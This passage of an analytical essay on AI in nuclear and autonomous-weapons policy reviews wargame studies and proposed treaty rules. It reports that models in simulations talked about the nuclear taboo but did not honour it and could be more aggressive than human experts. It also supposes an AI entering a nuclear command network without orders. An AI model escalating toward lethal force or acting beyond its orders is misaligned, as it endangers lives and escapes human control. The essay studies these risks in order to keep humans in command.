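The simulations don't show what a model would do if it controlled real weapons. Nobody could die, the ladder offered many nuclear options, and people did not play the same games for comparison. All three models are also out of date. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

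Payne's games do show that models can discuss the nuclear taboo fluently and still not act on it. The convention against nuclear use depends on what leaders expect of one another, and a government has much less basis for expecting restraint from a rival's software, which its owners can replace overnight. This is a good reason to have humans make the launch decision, and also a reason to worry about leaders who make it themselves but ask a model for advice, which the Lima statement allows.

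### Which version could last?

The nuclear launch rule will probably last longest, because each side would want to follow it even if the other did not. A ban on all machine decisions to kill is much less likely to last. An army that keeps a person in control loses battles when the enemy jams its radios, and its commanders can't see whether the enemy is keeping a person in control too. A commander who had lost hundreds of drones to jamming could easily come to suspect, with a probability of one-third, that the enemy was breaking the ban, and at that level restraint breaks down in Myerson's stag hunt.

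A narrower ban could cover autonomous weapons that target people, as the Red Cross has proposed, and leave those that attack missiles, radars or tanks under looser rules. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined, it would distinguish weapons meant for people from those meant for vehicles. It would allow the ship defenses that navies value most, but developers can retrain software that recognizes trucks to recognize soldiers.

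Two experts in a long-running US-China dialogue propose a different extension of the nuclear rule. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and wants both countries to share a definition of meaningful human control. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

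The victim of such an attack might detect it but could not tell whether a person had ordered it. The rule would be easier to enforce if it banned all attacks on nuclear command systems in peacetime and held each government responsible for whatever its AI did. Nobody would then have to prove who had made the decision. Each country would also lose a great deal if the other dropped its restraint, so the rule would be reciprocal, unlike the launch rule.

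Accidents would still be dangerous, because an AI might enter a nuclear network without orders and leave the other side only minutes to decide how to respond. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such incidents. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, and that they may need days to agree on a reply. Spying is also a problem, because an intruder needs much the same access to watch a nuclear network as to disable it, and neither country is likely to stop spying.
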